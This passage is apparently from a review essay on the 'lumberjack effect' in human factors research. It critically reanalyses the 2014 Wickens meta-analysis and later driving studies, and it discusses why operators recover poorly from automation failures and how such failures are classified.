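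Each experiment also simplified the work. The Berlin simulation was designed to reproduce the main mental demands of a control room, including doing several things at once, but it had only nine possible malfunctions, each with a known correct diagnosis. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, the readings always clearly contradicted it. In a real failure, an operator may have to decide whether to trust the automation or instruments that are ambiguous or broken.

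## The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The mixed results of the individual experiments could come from a moderate lumberjack effect or from none. Pooling helps to tell which, because chance errors in different studies tend to cancel out. Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and concluded that they had turned "conventional wisdom" into "statistical wisdom". That is fair for their result on routine performance, but they had much less evidence for their result on failures.

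### From experiments to ranks

Wickens and colleagues searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for reports not available from publishers. A study qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. This published rule is looser than the requirement to measure routine performance plus either failure performance or situation awareness. The icing experiment, for example, contributed only a figure for routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off by itself. Jamieson and Skraaning reject levels of automation as a design tool, but they call the selection criteria reasonable.

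One of the authors ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation, with manual work at 0, and two others checked the ranking. The outcomes were harder to put into a common form. One laboratory had recorded the seconds people took to find a fault, another the share of correct decisions, and a third how far a value strayed from its target. Wickens and colleagues sorted all of these into six groups:

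- routine performance on the main task
- return-to-manual performance on the main task
- performance on a second task while the automation worked
- performance on a second task after the automation was lost
- ratings of workload
- situation awareness

They then ranked the conditions within each study on each outcome. A significantly better condition got a higher rank, and conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. For example, if one of three conditions was significantly better than the other two, which did not differ from each other, it got rank 3 and the others got 1.5 each. If a study had measured the same outcome in several ways, they merged the rankings into one.

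Under this grouping, the failure figures cover only return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task after the automation stops. They don't show what happens when an aid keeps running but gives wrong output. Mistakes people made by following that output could count only as a loss of situation awareness. The failure figures therefore leave out several of the most striking failure results from the single experiments. The robotic arm study contributed to the situation awareness figures instead, and the icing and command-and-control experiments contributed nothing on failure.

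Counting such mistakes as lost awareness is also partly circular. Someone who follows an aid's wrong diagnosis may have lost track of the situation, or may have understood it well enough and trusted the aid anyway. The coding counts both as poor awareness, which partly builds in a link between awareness and how people handle wrong output.

### One correlation worked by hand

For each study and each outcome, Wickens and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It runs from +1, when both rankings put everything in the same order, to −1, when they put everything in opposite orders. The calculation compares the conditions two at a time:

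τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the number of pairs. C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs tied on degree of automation, and T₂ is the number tied on the outcome.

In the Berlin life-support experiment, for example, routine performance ranked lowest with manual work and highest with the execution aid. The diagnosis and advice aids tied in between.

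| Condition | Rank for degree of automation | Rank for routine performance |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 2.5 |
| Advice | 2 | 2.5 |
| Execution | 3 | 4 |

Four conditions make six pairs. In five of them, the more automated condition performed better, and the sixth pair, diagnosis and advice, is tied on performance. So C is 5, D is 0, T₁ is 0 and T₂ is 1, and tau is 5 / √(6 × 5), or +.913, the value Wickens and colleagues list for the study.

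When the students went back to working by hand, the diagnosis and advice groups again tied and the execution group did worse. The three aided groups form three pairs. One pair tied, and in the other two the more automated group did worse. Tau is therefore −2 / √(3 × 2), or −.816, which again matches the published figure.

Neither number measures how much better or worse anyone did. Tau would be −.816 whether the execution group did slightly worse than the others or much worse.

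The last step was to average the taus across studies and test whether the average differed from zero. The nine taus for return-to-manual performance have a mean of −.337 and a standard deviation of .465. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of nine gives a standard error of .155, and dividing the mean by that gives a t of about −2.18. If there were no relation, an average at least this far below zero would occur about 3% of the time.

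That 3% comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the researchers had predicted a direction, but it halves the p value. A two-tailed test gives about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

### What the ranks leave out

An ordinary meta-analysis pools effect sizes, such as the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations. Few of the 18 studies reported effect sizes, so requiring them would have excluded many. Effect sizes can sometimes be estimated from other published statistics, but these studies' statistics mostly showed whether several conditions differed, not whether performance rose or fell as automation increased. Using ranks instead was a sensible solution.

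Counting non-significant differences as ties makes tau depend on sample size as well as on the size of the effect. Suppose that nine of 14 people recover from a failure with a simple aid and five of 14 with a more automated one. The difference is not significant, so the two aids tie and tau is 0. If another laboratory runs the same experiment with 56 people per group and gets the same proportions, 36 against 20, the difference is significant and tau is −1. The two experiments then enter the average as different results, although their recovery rates were the same.

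This probably affects failures more than routine work, because each person often responds to only one failure. Ties pull the average towards zero, so the pooled correlation may understate how consistently recovery gets worse as automation increases. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse coding could have obscured trends within studies.

Correlations of +.51 for routine performance and −.34 for return-to-manual performance do not mean that the gains from automation exceed the losses. The gain could be two seconds and the loss a wrecked spacecraft, because correlations don't measure the practical consequences of either.

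The analysis also did not check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more often than null ones. Asking colleagues for unpublished reports would have helped a little.

### The pooled results

The counts below show how many studies showed the predicted relation, how many showed little or none, and how many showed the opposite. The p values are recalculated from the correlations that Wickens and colleagues list for the individual studies.

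| Outcome | Studies | Mean tau | Predicted / none / opposite | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 | below .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 / 3 / 1 | .03 |
| Second task, routine | 8 | +.29 | 3 / 5 / 0 | .04 |
| Second task after loss of automation | 3 | 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 | none |
| Rated workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 / 4 / 2 | .11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 / 4 / 2 | .05 |

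The improvement in routine performance is the best-supported finding. Only one study, on routing drones, found that routine performance got worse as automation increased. All but one of the studies with figures for both routine and return-to-manual performance had a more positive correlation with automation for routine performance. The exception, an air traffic control experiment, had correlations of zero for both.

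The evidence on workload is weaker than it appears in the article. The text gives the correlation for second tasks as +.03, evidently a misprint, since the table has +.29 and only that fits the accompanying t value. The p value for the workload ratings seems to be a real error. A t value of −1.28 from 12 studies, with 11 degrees of freedom, gives a one-tailed p of about .11, but the printed p is .056, almost exactly half, as if someone had halved a p value that was already one-tailed. In two studies, including Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, people rated their workload much higher as automation increased. The ratings therefore provide no statistically significant support for the prediction that workload falls, although the second-task results are in the predicted direction.

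The result for situation awareness is borderline, with a printed p of .049 and a recalculated p of .0503, but the difference matters only if 5% is treated as a strict cutoff. The manual condition is a larger concern. It is ranked 0, as the lowest degree of automation, so a correlation can come entirely from the contrast between having an aid and having none. This seems to have happened with the Berlin experiment, whose listed correlation for situation awareness is −.707. The formula gives exactly that value for four conditions when manual work comes out best and the three aids tie, which is the pattern in the students' responses to the wrong diagnosis.

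Wickens and colleagues suggest that loss of awareness accompanies poor recovery, noting that two studies with a strong trade-off also had strongly negative correlations for awareness. But the sharpest trade-off in their table, +1 against −1, comes from the Berlin sleep-loss study, which found no effect on awareness. They warn that they had too little statistical power to be confident about the link.

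### The claimed boundary between analysis and action

Wickens and colleagues also looked for factors that made the overall pattern stronger or weaker. They found no visible difference between students and experts, though there were few experts, or between people handling more or fewer tasks at once. Displays that showed more clearly what the automation was doing did not help noticeably either, but Wickens and colleagues were reluctant to conclude much from so few studies. They could not examine training that exposes people to a failure in advance, because none of the 18 studies had used it.

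Correlations were stronger in the six studies that compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these studies, Wickens and colleagues report a mean correlation of +.68 with routine performance, against +.51 overall, and −.90 with return-to-manual performance, against −.34 overall. They concluded that the danger grows sharply once automation starts selecting actions.

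This would be very useful to a designer if it held up. A hospital could let software detect symptoms and make diagnoses at fairly little risk, but think hard before letting it recommend treatments. Wickens and colleagues advise keeping people at least somewhat involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery by hand is a serious concern. They present this as more precise than the older advice to aim for a medium level of automation. They doubt that advice because their results suggested that every increase in automation has some downside.

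However, the −.90 comes from only the two of the six studies that have return-to-manual figures, the main Berlin experiment (−.816) and the sleep-loss study (−1), which average −.91. Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who wrote the meta-analysis with two others, also co-wrote both studies. The other four studies cover only routine performance. The six correlations listed for routine performance average +.74, not +.68, though the difference matters little.

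In the main Berlin experiment, the drop also came one stage later than the supposed boundary. That boundary lies between the diagnosis aid and the advice aid, but those two groups recovered equally well. Only the group whose aid carried out the actions did worse. A study that compares conditions on both sides of a boundary can still find its effect elsewhere, and a single tau cannot show where the effect occurred.

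So at most one of the pooled studies, the sleep-loss study, is evidence that manual recovery suffers when automation moves from analysis to selection. Wickens and colleagues found this boundary by trying several factors on the same small set of studies, so one factor might have stood out by chance.

The boundary may still be right, and the command-and-control results with incorrect aids are consistent with it. But the −.90 does not include those results, and a claim about misleading advice needs a separate test.

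### How much depends on two studies

The overall failure result depends heavily on the same two Berlin studies. Without them, seven correlations remain: −.84, −.41, −.33, 0, 0, +.03 and +.33. Their mean is about −.17 (t(6) ≈ −1.2, one-tailed p ≈ .14). Most of this remaining effect comes from Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, and removing that too leaves six correlations with a mean of only −.06.

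This test is harsh because removing the two strongest results will weaken any average, and nothing suggests that these two experiments were badly done. The seven remaining studies also don't show that the effect is absent, because the 95% confidence interval around their mean runs from about −.53 to +.18, which includes the original −.34 as well as zero.

The weak relation in the recalculation would be expected if the boundary matters, because none of the seven studies crosses it by Wickens and colleagues' classification. A sceptic could reply that the effect is clear in one research group's experiments and only faint elsewhere. The pooled data cannot separate the effect of crossing the boundary from differences between research groups, because the studies that cross it and report recovery by hand are the same studies that come from that group.

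The t test treats the nine studies as independent, but Endsley, Kaber or both wrote four of them, Lorenz and colleagues wrote two, Onnasch and Manzey wrote two, and Metzger and Parasuraman wrote one. Studies by the same people tend to share tasks, measures and ways of training participants, so the nine probably provide less evidence than nine independent studies would, though nobody can say how much less.

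The data cannot establish even that every increase in automation makes failure recovery somewhat worse, because tau does not distinguish a steady decline from a flat line with a drop at the end. The return-to-manual results in the main Berlin experiment look more like the second pattern.

### Later meta-analyses, mostly of driving

Later researchers have mostly pooled evidence on narrower questions, many of them about cars. Driving studies are easier to combine because the task is roughly the same in each and the levels of automation have standard definitions. A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. More highly automated cars let drivers do something else until the car signals them to take over.

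*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled effect sizes from 41 articles with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in workload between manual and partly automated driving. The estimate was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15, on a scale where 0.2 counts as a small effect. This null result is much more precise than any the 2014 data could have produced.

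The results varied somewhat with the measure. Drivers tended to rate manual driving as more demanding, but the difference was not significant. Heart rate, brain activity and other physiological signs showed no difference. Tests of how fast drivers responded to an occasional signal suggested slightly more workload with the automation on, but Vasta and Biondi caution that people may also respond slowly because they have too little to do.

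Drivers rated manual driving as clearly harder, by 0.58, when they had a second task in both conditions. In studies without a second task, the difference was 0.06. This makes sense if watching the car takes about as much effort as driving it but makes it easier to do something else at the same time. It may also help explain the mixed workload results in the 2014 meta-analysis, which included studies with anything from one task to several.

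Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the workload studies, where less precise studies tended to report larger effects. They take this as a further reason to doubt that a real difference exists, since some null results were probably never published.

Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. The effect was moderate (0.51), with no sign of publication bias. They also engaged more in other activities, such as using a phone, but this increase came almost entirely from three simulator samples, and the studies on real roads showed no significant difference. The lumberjack account would predict this reduced attention to the road, but it occurred without the predicted drop in overall workload.

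An earlier review by Shahini and Zahabi (2022) pooled 45 studies and found that drivers reported more workload in manual driving than in partly or highly automated driving. Vasta and Biondi report that *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) also found more workload in manual driving, but they note that it relied on drivers' own ratings, mostly in simulators, and included highly automated cars. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it seems, because drivers who are allowed to stop watching the road have less to do, but those who must keep watching may not.

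The 2014 driving review is also among the few that compare degrees of automation. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance, so the driver still has to attend to the road, whereas a highly automated car lets the driver attend to other things. When drivers took up other tasks, their situation awareness was worse with both systems than in manual driving. This suggests that a higher degree of automation does harm by making distraction possible, and that a driver who keeps watching might avoid that harm.

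*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The association holds across many kinds of task and is not specific to automation or its failures, so it makes the proposed link between lost awareness and worse performance more plausible but does not test it.

Shahini and Zahabi found that drivers handled critical incidents more safely in manual driving than in partly or highly automated driving. This supports the claim that automation can leave people worse prepared for failures, and it draws on far more studies than the nine from 2014. But it compares each level of automation only with manual driving, so drivers could be equally bad at both levels.

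*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) examines how quickly drivers take back control, using 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. It compares conditions within studies, compares studies with one another, and combines the two approaches. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already met a take-over in the experiment, and when they could hear or feel the warning. Drivers were also faster if they were not holding a device or doing a visual task. The paper does not list the level of automation among the factors that were consistent across the three analyses.

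Takeover time measures only part of recovery, since a driver can grab the wheel quickly and steer badly. It also depends far more on the circumstances than on most other factors. Average times ranged from under a second, for drivers who had to brake at a red stop sign, to almost 20 seconds, for drivers who had a 60-second countdown. A higher level of automation might still slow drivers down indirectly, by allowing them to pick up the phone.

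## Why people respond worse when a higher degree of automation fails

When automation fails, a person has to notice the failure, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. A higher degree of automation could make any of these steps harder.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave each of 204 students one of two aids in a simulated air traffic control task. The lower-degree aid highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student judged which ones needed action. The higher-degree aid found the real conflicts and directed one aircraft in each pair to climb. Both aids missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

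Students with the higher-degree aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, though they resolved about as many as the other group.

| Step | What the student has to do when the aid misses a conflict | What the higher-degree aid normally takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spot two aircraft that nothing has marked | The routine need to compare flight paths |
| Understand | Work out whether and where they will come too close | Practice at this judgement, and a fresh memory of the traffic |
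| Choose | Decide to intervene | The decision itself |
| Carry out | Select the two aircraft | The need to give commands |

The last two steps were easy here because one aircraft climbed as soon as the student selected the pair, so most of the delay probably came from noticing and understanding the conflict. But students with the lower-degree aid may also have been more willing to intervene, since they more often tried to separate aircraft that were not in conflict. That willingness would make them faster even if they understood the traffic no better.

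### Looking less at the evidence

People may miss a failure because they have stopped checking the information that would reveal it. Researchers call this complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as monitoring an automated system less often than some standard requires, with worse performance as a result. By this definition, a clinician who checks an infusion pump once an hour is not complacent if hourly checks are enough.

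Researchers often measure complacency by whether people miss a failure or respond to it slowly. Complacency measured this way can't explain the poor response, because the poor response is what was measured. Eye tracking avoids this problem by recording how often people look at the automation. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of ways to measure trust, reports that people monitor automation less when they trust it more.

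According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detect more failures when the automation is less reliable, but even then they detect fewer than people working by hand.

None of this shows what happens as the degree of automation rises. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students trusted the higher-degree aid more than the lower-degree one, by about 0.95 standard deviations, although both aids missed a fifth of conflicts. But trust did not predict how quickly students resolved a missed conflict, and they were somewhat more likely to resolve one when their trust had recently been above their own average. An earlier experiment by the same group, with the same higher-degree aid, found that rising trust slowed people down. The evidence that people recover worse because they trust a more automated system more is therefore mixed.

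For the robotic arm, Wickens and others built a model that predicts where operators look, and therefore how late they will notice the arm leaving its proper path. Because an autopilot moves the arm smoothly and operators expect no trouble from it, the model predicts that they will seldom look at the display that shows the error. Its predictions correlated at .97 with how often the arm hit or came too close to a hazard. But there were only three conditions to predict, and with three points, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, arises by chance about 16% of the time.

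Operators also did worse than the model predicted. Wickens thinks they were looking at the display without paying attention to it. The Berlin life-support experiment supports this, since most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* links disengagement from a supervisory task and declining vigilance to different patterns of eye movement, so eye tracking may eventually help show whether people are paying attention as well as where they are looking.

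### Remembering one's own choices

People remember what they produced themselves better than what someone else gave them. Psychologists call this the generation effect and first studied it with word lists. Wickens applies it to automation with the phrase "if you don't act, you can't remember".

A controller who has just sent an aircraft up to 38,000 feet will probably remember that it is there. If an aid gave the instruction, the controller may have to look up the aircraft's altitude before deciding whether another can safely climb to it. Losing the generation effect could therefore slow a person's response even if they look at the displays as often as before.

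*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings that fits this explanation. Participants used either a path they had planned themselves or one the automation proposed. They performed better with the automatic path but had significantly poorer situation awareness. However, people who plan a path have to study the surroundings more closely, so they may have known more because they had looked more. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same information for the same time and let only half of them choose the path.

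Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment is harder to reconcile with the generation effect, because automating the choice between options raised participants' awareness of the situation. Automating the actions harmed recovery, which suggests that doing the work may help people recover as much as deciding what to do.

### Attention that goes to other tasks

Automation frees attention, which people then give to other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

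Reduced monitoring and reallocated attention are hard to separate as causes, since people may look less at the automated task because they are looking at another one. The fault may therefore lie with whoever assigns the work. If a hospital gives clinicians more patients because its pumps are automated, the extra work takes up the attention they would need to catch a wrong dose.

The freed attention does not always benefit the other tasks, as the slower responses of Hancock's pilots under full automation showed.

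Spare capacity can also help people recover, if they still have it when the failure comes. In one analysis of drivers taking back control, those with better situation awareness responded to the request sooner, but spare mental capacity had more influence on how well they then drove. In air traffic control, Griffiths and colleagues similarly found that students' odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. This is some evidence against the theory that people handle failures badly because automation leaves them with too little to do.

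Unused skills also fade, as Bainbridge argued. The Berlin execution group may have shown an early sign of this, but most experiments are far too short to show the effect of years without practice.

### Why it should matter who chooses the action

The 2014 meta-analysis claimed that failures become much more harmful once automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. The causes above suggest that this is because a person who still has to choose an action must consult the evidence as part of the job.

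Suppose hospital software wrongly diagnoses a bacterial infection. A clinician who has to choose the antibiotic will look up the patient's allergies, kidney function and recent test results, and may notice that some of these do not fit an infection. If the software also recommends a drug, the clinician can approve it without opening the record. Checking the record is then extra work that takes time from the next patient. The clinician is also less likely to remember details they did not use to make a decision themselves.

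This explanation holds only if people need the evidence that would expose the error to choose an action. In the Berlin experiment they largely did not, because students could work out the repair from the name of the fault alone. Students in the diagnosis group still had to choose the repair themselves, but they could choose the right repair for a fault that did not exist. They followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as students in the advice group.

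In the air traffic task, by contrast, students with the lower-degree aid had to compare flight paths before every decision to intervene, which was the same judgement they needed when the aid missed a conflict. Their faster recovery supports the proposed boundary and comes from outside the Berlin group. But the higher-degree aid both selected and carried out the action, so the experiment cannot show which of the two made the difference.

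### Whether lost awareness causes the poor response

Apart from fading skill, these causes are all supposed to work by reducing situation awareness. Awareness would then be a mediator, the link through which the degree of automation affects recovery. If so, three things should be true:

- Awareness falls as the degree of automation rises.
- At the same degree, people with poorer awareness recover worse.
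- The gap in recovery between degrees shrinks when people with equal awareness are compared.

The 2014 meta-analysis gives only borderline support for the first. On the second, Endsley cites two studies in which awareness correlated with how long people took to resume manual control after a problem with the automation. The meta-analysis also offers weak evidence of a connection. In the seven studies with figures for both awareness and recovery, recovery tended to decline more consistently with automation when awareness did too (a correlation of about .65, p ≈ .10). But this correlation is across studies, so another difference between them, such as a harder task, could worsen both. The coding also counted following wrong advice as lost awareness, which may inflate the correlation.

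Researchers have rarely tested the third. Griffiths and colleagues ran a fairly similar test of other possible mediators, asking students about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement every three minutes. None of the four clearly accounts for the 12.1-second delay. Trust differed most between the two aids but did not predict speed. With the higher-degree aid, students were 3.39 seconds faster for each additional point of engagement, but engagement did not predict speed when the two groups were combined. The researchers left out situation awareness because measuring it would have lengthened the experiment and interrupted the task more.

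In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tried to separate two ways people can depend too much on automation. Participants ran a simulated process control system. Some had a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then either disappeared or gave wrong advice, while a control group had no aid.

People whose aid disappeared took longer to make a diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking it against other evidence.

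People may have responded slowly after the aid disappeared because they had lost track of the system, but surprise or lack of recent practice could also explain the delay. The larger loss from wrong advice suggests that poor awareness of the system is not the only cause, since a person who knows its state fairly well may still defer to a confident recommendation. Because the experiment compared having the aid with not having it, it does not show whether a higher degree of automation makes either problem worse.

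Another difficulty is that automation sometimes improves awareness, as it did in Endsley and Kaber's experiment. Endsley attributes this to people having more time to take in information, at least at first. In a 2024 reply to critics of the lumberjack effect, Endsley argued that this gain disappears when people have other tasks, and that their attention drifts away from the automated task over time. On this view, automation makes awareness more variable, improving it when people make an effort and reducing it when they are busy or distracted. That could explain the weak average result, because an average can obscure the moments of distraction, when a failure does the most harm.

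However, the studies in the 2014 meta-analysis do not show the pattern Endsley describes. Of the 11 with data on awareness, three gave people one task and eight gave them several. The mean correlation between awareness and degree of automation was −.29 in the single-task studies and −.30 in the others. One of the eight, a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley, is among the three studies that Endsley cites for the disappearing gain, but the meta-analysis lists it with a correlation of +.26. Three single-task studies are too few to refute Endsley's claim, and they differ from the multiple-task studies in many other ways. Testing the same automation with and without a second task would be more informative.

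Accidents provide some support for loss of awareness as a cause. Endsley classified 58% of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents as cases in which pilots had lost awareness because they were no longer closely involved in the task. But 36% involved trouble operating the automation, which can happen even when a pilot understands the situation. Some accidents were counted in more than one category. Endsley also classified them after the outcomes were known, when it is easy to see what a crew should have noticed.

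A more direct test is to change people's awareness while keeping the degree of automation the same. In the air traffic experiment Wickens describes, in which the automation gave wrong advice, half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes. Those with the display had better situation awareness and did much better when the advice first failed. This is the best evidence here that awareness affects recovery, but the display also made it easier to see that the recommended manoeuvre would lead to another conflict. Participants may have recovered because the display showed them the information when they needed it, even if they had followed the traffic no more closely beforehand.

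## Kinds of automation failure and the effect of a first failure

Most of these explanations assume that anyone who looks carefully can find the evidence of a failure. That depends on what has gone wrong, and researchers use "failure" for quite different events.

| What happens | Example | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The automation stops | A car's lane-keeping system switches off in heavy rain and sounds a warning | Take over quickly |
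| The automation gives wrong output | An air traffic aid recommends a manoeuvre that leads towards a third aircraft | Doubt the advice and compare it with the traffic |
| The automation works as designed on bad sensor data | An automatic throttle cuts power because an altimeter reads far too low | Discover that the reading is false and work out which systems use it |
| The automation works as designed in conditions nobody planned for | A cockpit door opens after a loss of cabin pressure and blocks a lavatory door | Realise that the programmed response is wrong here |
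| The equipment breaks while the automation is sound | An aircraft leaks fuel | Find a fault that the automation may be hiding |

The throttle example is Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty radio altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the ground, indicated that the aircraft had almost landed. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the automatic throttle then wrongly entered its flare mode, the setting for the last moments before touchdown, and reduced power. The autopilot meanwhile continued the approach, and the aircraft lost speed until it stalled.

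Skraaning and Jamieson list Air Transat Flight 236, which had a fuel leak in 2001, as a case in which an active automatic system concealed a failed component. Even when automation stops completely, the operators can fail to notice. On Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, the crew accidentally disengaged part of the autopilot and did not realise that the aircraft was descending. Experiments on return-to-manual performance usually leave out the difficulty of noticing, because participants know that the automation has stopped.

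Bad sensor data is another reason to expect more harm at higher degrees of automation. On the Turkish Airlines flight, the automatic throttle acted on the false height by itself, while a display showing that height would have misled the pilots only if they had relied on it.

### A taxonomy of failures

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers have defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about it. If only a fault in the automation itself counts, the Turkish Airlines crash arguably involved no automation failure, since the throttle responded as programmed. If any unexpected behaviour counts, two researchers can claim to study automation failure while studying unrelated events. The dispute over whether a stuck valve in their nuclear control room study was a proper test of the lumberjack effect is also about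 how to define failure.

They sort failures into three categories:

- **Elementary failures** affect one part of the automation, as when a program contains an error or a system loses power.
- **Systemic failures** come from the way parts work together. A sensor may supply false data, or two automatic systems may work against each other.
- **Interaction breakdowns** come from a poor fit between the automation and its users, who may not be able to see which mode it is in.

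A separate group covers human and organisational slips, such as switching the automation off by accident or training operators badly.

Skraaning and Jamieson complained that experiments rely almost entirely on a sudden, unexplained loss of function. The journal published 15 commentaries on their article in a 2024 special issue. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson note that none of the commentaries defended the usual laboratory failures as representative, a silence they call conspicuous. The silence is weak evidence of agreement, though, because the commentators were responding to a taxonomy and many had other concerns.

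Kanaan and Donmez supplied better evidence in their commentary, which reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and placed 93 failures in the taxonomy. They counted 82 studies (88%) that used interaction breakdowns, in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. They also counted 22 that used takeovers an elementary failure could have caused, and only two that used systemic failures. The rejoinder quotes the 22 as 20%, but 22 out of 93 is 24%. The counts add up to 106, more than 93, so some studies presumably fell into more than one category.

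Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge that this challenges their suggestion that experimenters use almost nothing but unexplained loss. But Kanaan and Donmez also found that many of the studies used similar takeover scenarios, which supports Skraaning and Jamieson's broader complaint about a lack of variety. The division between 82 and 22 may matter little to the people tested, because a driver whose car suddenly hands back control has much the same task whether the cause was a hidden mode or a programming error.

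Kanaan and Donmez suggest that experimenters may be guessing how new technology will fail, may lack the resources to build realistic failures, or may find a takeover convenient. Some may not need a variety of failures to answer their research question.

### Whether people respond differently

Endsley objected that there is no evidence that people respond differently to different categories of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson concede this in their rejoinder. They say they are now testing nuclear operators on systemic failures in a simulator to find out whether these failures cause difficulties before looking for remedies.

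Other experiments suggest that the kind of failure does matter, though not necessarily according to the taxonomy's categories. In the 2015 process control experiment by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, found that drivers had their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better when cues signaled that a failure was coming.

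Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, describes a 2021 experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three photographed targets with a simulated drone. One member of each team worked for the experimenters and posed as an AI. Sometimes the display stopped showing location information, and the two real participants worked around this by sharing what they knew. At other times the supposed AI misunderstood them. They could overcome this only by repeating the request, and teams often gave up and moved on without the photograph. Some participants assumed they were at fault because they thought the AI should know the task better than they did.

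Cooke attributes the difference to people expecting more of an autonomous teammate than of ordinary automation. The teams may also have had another source for the missing information but nobody else to carry out the request. That would fit the lumberjack effect, since the display only supplied information while the teammate acted on it, but the two failures differed in too many ways to tell whether this explains the difference.

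In these experiments, people's responses depended on what they could see and do, and people may not know or care where a failure began. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators regard any loss of automated support as a failure of the automation, even if an engineer would trace it to a sensor.

A failure's origin can still matter if it affects the evidence people have. MCAS was software on the Boeing 737 MAX for pushing the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall. It activated when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too high, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then adjusted the trim for 8.5 seconds to lower the nose, and repeated this for as long as those conditions held. Before the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, a false reading made the angle appear too high.

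Boeing had expected pilots to handle a failure of this system with an existing checklist. But the instrument faults that triggered the failure also produced many alarms and false readings, so the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems when the nose went down. The pilots' instruments did not show the angle reading, but Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching it would have recognised it as false, because it indicated a stall while the aircraft was climbing normally.

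The students in the Berlin life-support experiment, by contrast, could always trust their readings. Experiments like this may therefore underestimate how badly people cope when a single fault both causes the automation to err and corrupts the readings that would reveal the error.

### Overlapping categories and wider systems

The psychologist Shayne Loft questioned whether the categories were distinct. For example, an aid that gives misleading advice could have an elementary failure or an interaction breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that an elementary failure involves a loss of function, whereas a breakdown reflects a weakness in how the designers arranged the interaction. They distinguished hidden modes from hidden errors in logic on the grounds that designers usually create the modes on purpose, however unwisely.

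Grouping failures this way may help an engineer trace a fault, but it is less useful for predicting how a pilot will respond, since the pilot cannot see what the designer intended. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that failures in different categories may affect an operator similarly, and say they grouped failures by shared characteristics rather than by effects. Their examples show that the boundaries are hard to apply. They place the Turkish Airlines crash under both systemic failures and interaction breakdowns. They also classify a faulty sensor as a systemic failure, but the icing of an airspeed instrument on another flight as an elementary one.

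Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, proposes labels that can overlap instead. For example, unfamiliarity with the automation could be labelled both as inadequate training and as a poor interface that made so much training necessary. The people responsible for each would then have a reason to solve the problem together. Chiou also worries that, after an accident, the phrase "automation failure" leads investigators to blame the technology and "human performance challenges" leads them to blame the operator, while neither draws attention to an organisation that never tested the two together.

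Cooke would widen the system further to include all the people and machines involved, and predict how they respond together to a failure. This makes sense for a cockpit or control room, where one person may catch another's mistake. Skraaning and Jamieson sympathise, but answer that such principles are hard to turn into experiments, even with a realistic simulator, and that a definition covering every bad outcome would distinguish very little. They did reword parts of the taxonomy so that readers would be less likely to blame operators.

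Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, doubts that defining failures should be the main task. Mumaw argues that human factors researchers should mainly specify how an interface shows what the automation is doing, including whether its data are valid, because accidents also happen when the automation works as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson consider this too reactive and want to understand recurring failures before designing remedies. However, Mumaw's approach directly addresses what the pilots lacked in the Turkish Airlines and Boeing cases.

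### The first failure

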